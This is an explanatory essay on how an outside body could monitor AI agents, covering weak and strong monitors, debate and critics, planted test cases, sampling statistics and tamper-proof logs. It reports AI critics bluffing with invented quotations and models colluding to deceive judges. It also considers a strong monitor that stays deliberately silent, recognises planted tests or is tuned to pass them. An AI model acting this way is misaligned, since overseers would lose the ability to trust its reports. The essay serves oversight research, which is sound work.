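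**Checkable explanations.** Training a model to explain itself can make it less accurate. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. It got 60% right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. A strong monitor that lost this much accuracy might be little better than the weak one.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get the answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check, without changing the answers. The translator also wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers, so that the verifier learned to reject them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. A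 single model trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3%.

A developer could therefore leave its best monitor unchanged and train a separate model to explain the verdicts. But the experiment used small, old models, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check. Training the verifier also required the correct answers, and nobody has a large collection of frontier agents' transcripts with every case of misbehaviour labelled.

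Elasky and colleagues gave weak judges a critic to help them assess answers to 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. The judges saw each problem in full, so the critic's only advantage was skill. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected barely rose.

A critic helped even a judge that was very weak at solving the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it judged, yet Flash's score on judging answers rose by 14 points with a critic. This is some of the best evidence available for a weak outside monitor, although an agent's run, unlike a puzzle, often has no definite answer.

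Given the two failed pairings, an outside body could test in advance whether the critic is better than the weak monitor at recognising bad runs, and whether the weak monitor still does its own checking when it has a critic. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases, but with a critic this fell to 16% to 31%. The outside body could also save money by asking for a single criticism, because further exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings.

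Kenton and colleagues did find an extra exchange useful when they trained a model on the judge's verdicts. They weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The trained model still became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge, provided it could reply to its critic. The critics also learned to bluff, sometimes with invented quotations. A program could catch invented quotations by searching the transcript for the quoted words before the weak monitor read the argument.

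**People and weak models as judges.** Debate may help human reviewers more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on ten scientific and technological topics. Non-expert human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who heard from only one adviser did not improve.

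Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, but a weighted vote among people raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weak judges may do better when the strong models advising them cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method, but stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

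Cooperation is risky for monitoring, though, because two models disposed to protect the agent could coordinate on a false account. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might collude to deceive the judge even in a debate. An outside body should therefore prefer a critic from a different developer, if it can get one without sending transcripts to a rival.

### The outsider tests the strong monitor

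In the last design, the strong monitor reads the transcripts and the outside body tests it. The outside body writes transcripts that contain misbehaviour, mixes them with the monitor's normal traffic and counts how many the monitor flags. It also replays recorded incidents, as OpenAI did with the July break-in. The developer still sets the threshold for everyday use and must use the same one in the test, while the outside body decides what result is good enough.

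The outside body can give the weak monitor the same test as the strong one. If the strong monitor often misses cases that the weak one catches, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, and the outside body should look for a fault or deliberate silence. The outside body can also test whether the weak monitor can tell the planted transcripts from real ones. If the weak monitor can, the strong one almost certainly can too, and the strong monitor's test results mean less.

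If a monitor misses a share *m* of bad runs, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent test cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the monitor catches all 300 planted cases, that supports a miss rate of at most about 1%. A single miss raises this limit to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the monitor would have to catch all of about 3,000 cases.

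The cases have to be independent for this to work. If the outside body wrote ten stories and made 30 slight variations of each, the monitor might catch or miss all 30 variations of a story together. The test would then provide little more evidence than ten cases, and a perfect result would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most about 26%.

Real cases also have to resemble the planted ones. Suppose a fifth of real misbehaviour is of a kind that the test didn't include, and the monitor misses half of it. The overall miss rate could then be almost 11% even if the monitor caught all 300 planted cases, and testing it on more cases of the same kinds would not reveal the problem.

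*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) studies how to estimate the chance that a monitor would fail to flag an undeployed agent's first dangerous action, before any real example of such an action exists. The study keeps the agent and the monitor fixed and measures how the miss rate varies with the method used to generate test cases, a choice that can mislead the people running the test.

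The agent was based on Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that the researchers could retrain to produce test cases. A regulator would need the developer's help to do this with a closed frontier agent, and the developer would then know what was in the test. As a compromise, outsiders could generate the cases on the developer's premises and keep them from the team that builds the monitor.

Planted cases should also go through the whole review process. GovAI recommends that companies report how many synthetic attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. If a monitor flags 95% of planted cases, later filters pass on 60% of these, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see, reviewers escalate only 51% of the planted cases overall. Improving the filters would help much more here than improving the monitor.

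Embedded evaluators are well placed to run such tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that they check whether some traffic is exempt from monitoring or goes to a weaker monitor by mistake. The closest precedent is the three-week examination of OpenAI's system by staff from METR and Redwood Research.

### How well do the objections hold up?

A developer could tune its monitor to pass the tests. Some tuning is welcome, since a monitor that learns from a wide range of test cases may also get better at catching real misbehaviour. But it could also learn to recognise only those cases. Keeping the tests secret is a good way to prevent this, but they don't stay secret for long, because the developer's reviewers see each planted case the monitor flags.

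The outside body therefore needs a steady supply of new cases, and it should compare the monitor's results on new and old ones. If the monitor catches 95% of 300 old cases but only 80% of 300 new ones of similar difficulty, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Writing 300 cases every three months, or 1,200 a year, would be a lot of work for a small agency, but much less than reading the alerts from a second monitor on all traffic.

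Another objection is that the weak monitor may defer to the strong one. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), AI judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The advisers in such experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time, so deference does more harm there than it would with a strong monitor that was usually right. But deference would still do harm when the strong monitor was wrong, and those are the cases for which the outside body wanted a second opinion.

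In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single adviser that was confidently wrong sharply reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge of claims about Covid and the climate, while accuracy stayed higher with debate. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed as much by a weak adviser as by a strong one, so a weak monitor might not distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

When both monitors read everything, or the weak one rechecks a sample, the weak monitor doesn't need to see the strong one's verdict, so it is easy to keep it from deferring. When the strong monitor presents evidence, the weak one can first read the transcript and record a suspicion score. If that score drops sharply after the weak monitor reads the strong one's argument, a person should review the run.

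But people can't review every disagreement. With false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the monitors would disagree on about 5,900 of the 5,950 innocent runs that either of them flagged, so reviewing only the disagreements would save almost no work. The outside body would have to choose the disagreements with the highest suspicion scores from the weak monitor, or those from the most dangerous kinds of run.

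Human reviewers are also open to persuasion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

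The effect could be smaller in practice, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The participants also had to rely on the debaters' account of the story, while a reviewer at an AI company can read the transcript, check the logs and ask the engineer who set the task. The study is still a good reason to make reviewers look at the evidence before they read any model's argument about it.

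Logs that the developer can't alter would help both the reviewers and the weak monitor. The outside body could receive a copy of the logs as the computers produced them, or hourly checksums if the contents were too sensitive. Either method would reveal later edits but wouldn't correct a record that was wrong from the start, so the logs still have to come from systems that agents can't alter.

The hardest objection to answer is that sampling misses rare events. Secret tests, secure logs and human review don't make a 5% sample any more likely to include a particular run. Sampling can reveal misbehaviour that recurs, but if a single act could cause a catastrophe, the weak monitor has to read every run where that act is possible. On those runs, the outside body should accept a higher false-alarm rate and pay for the extra reviewers.
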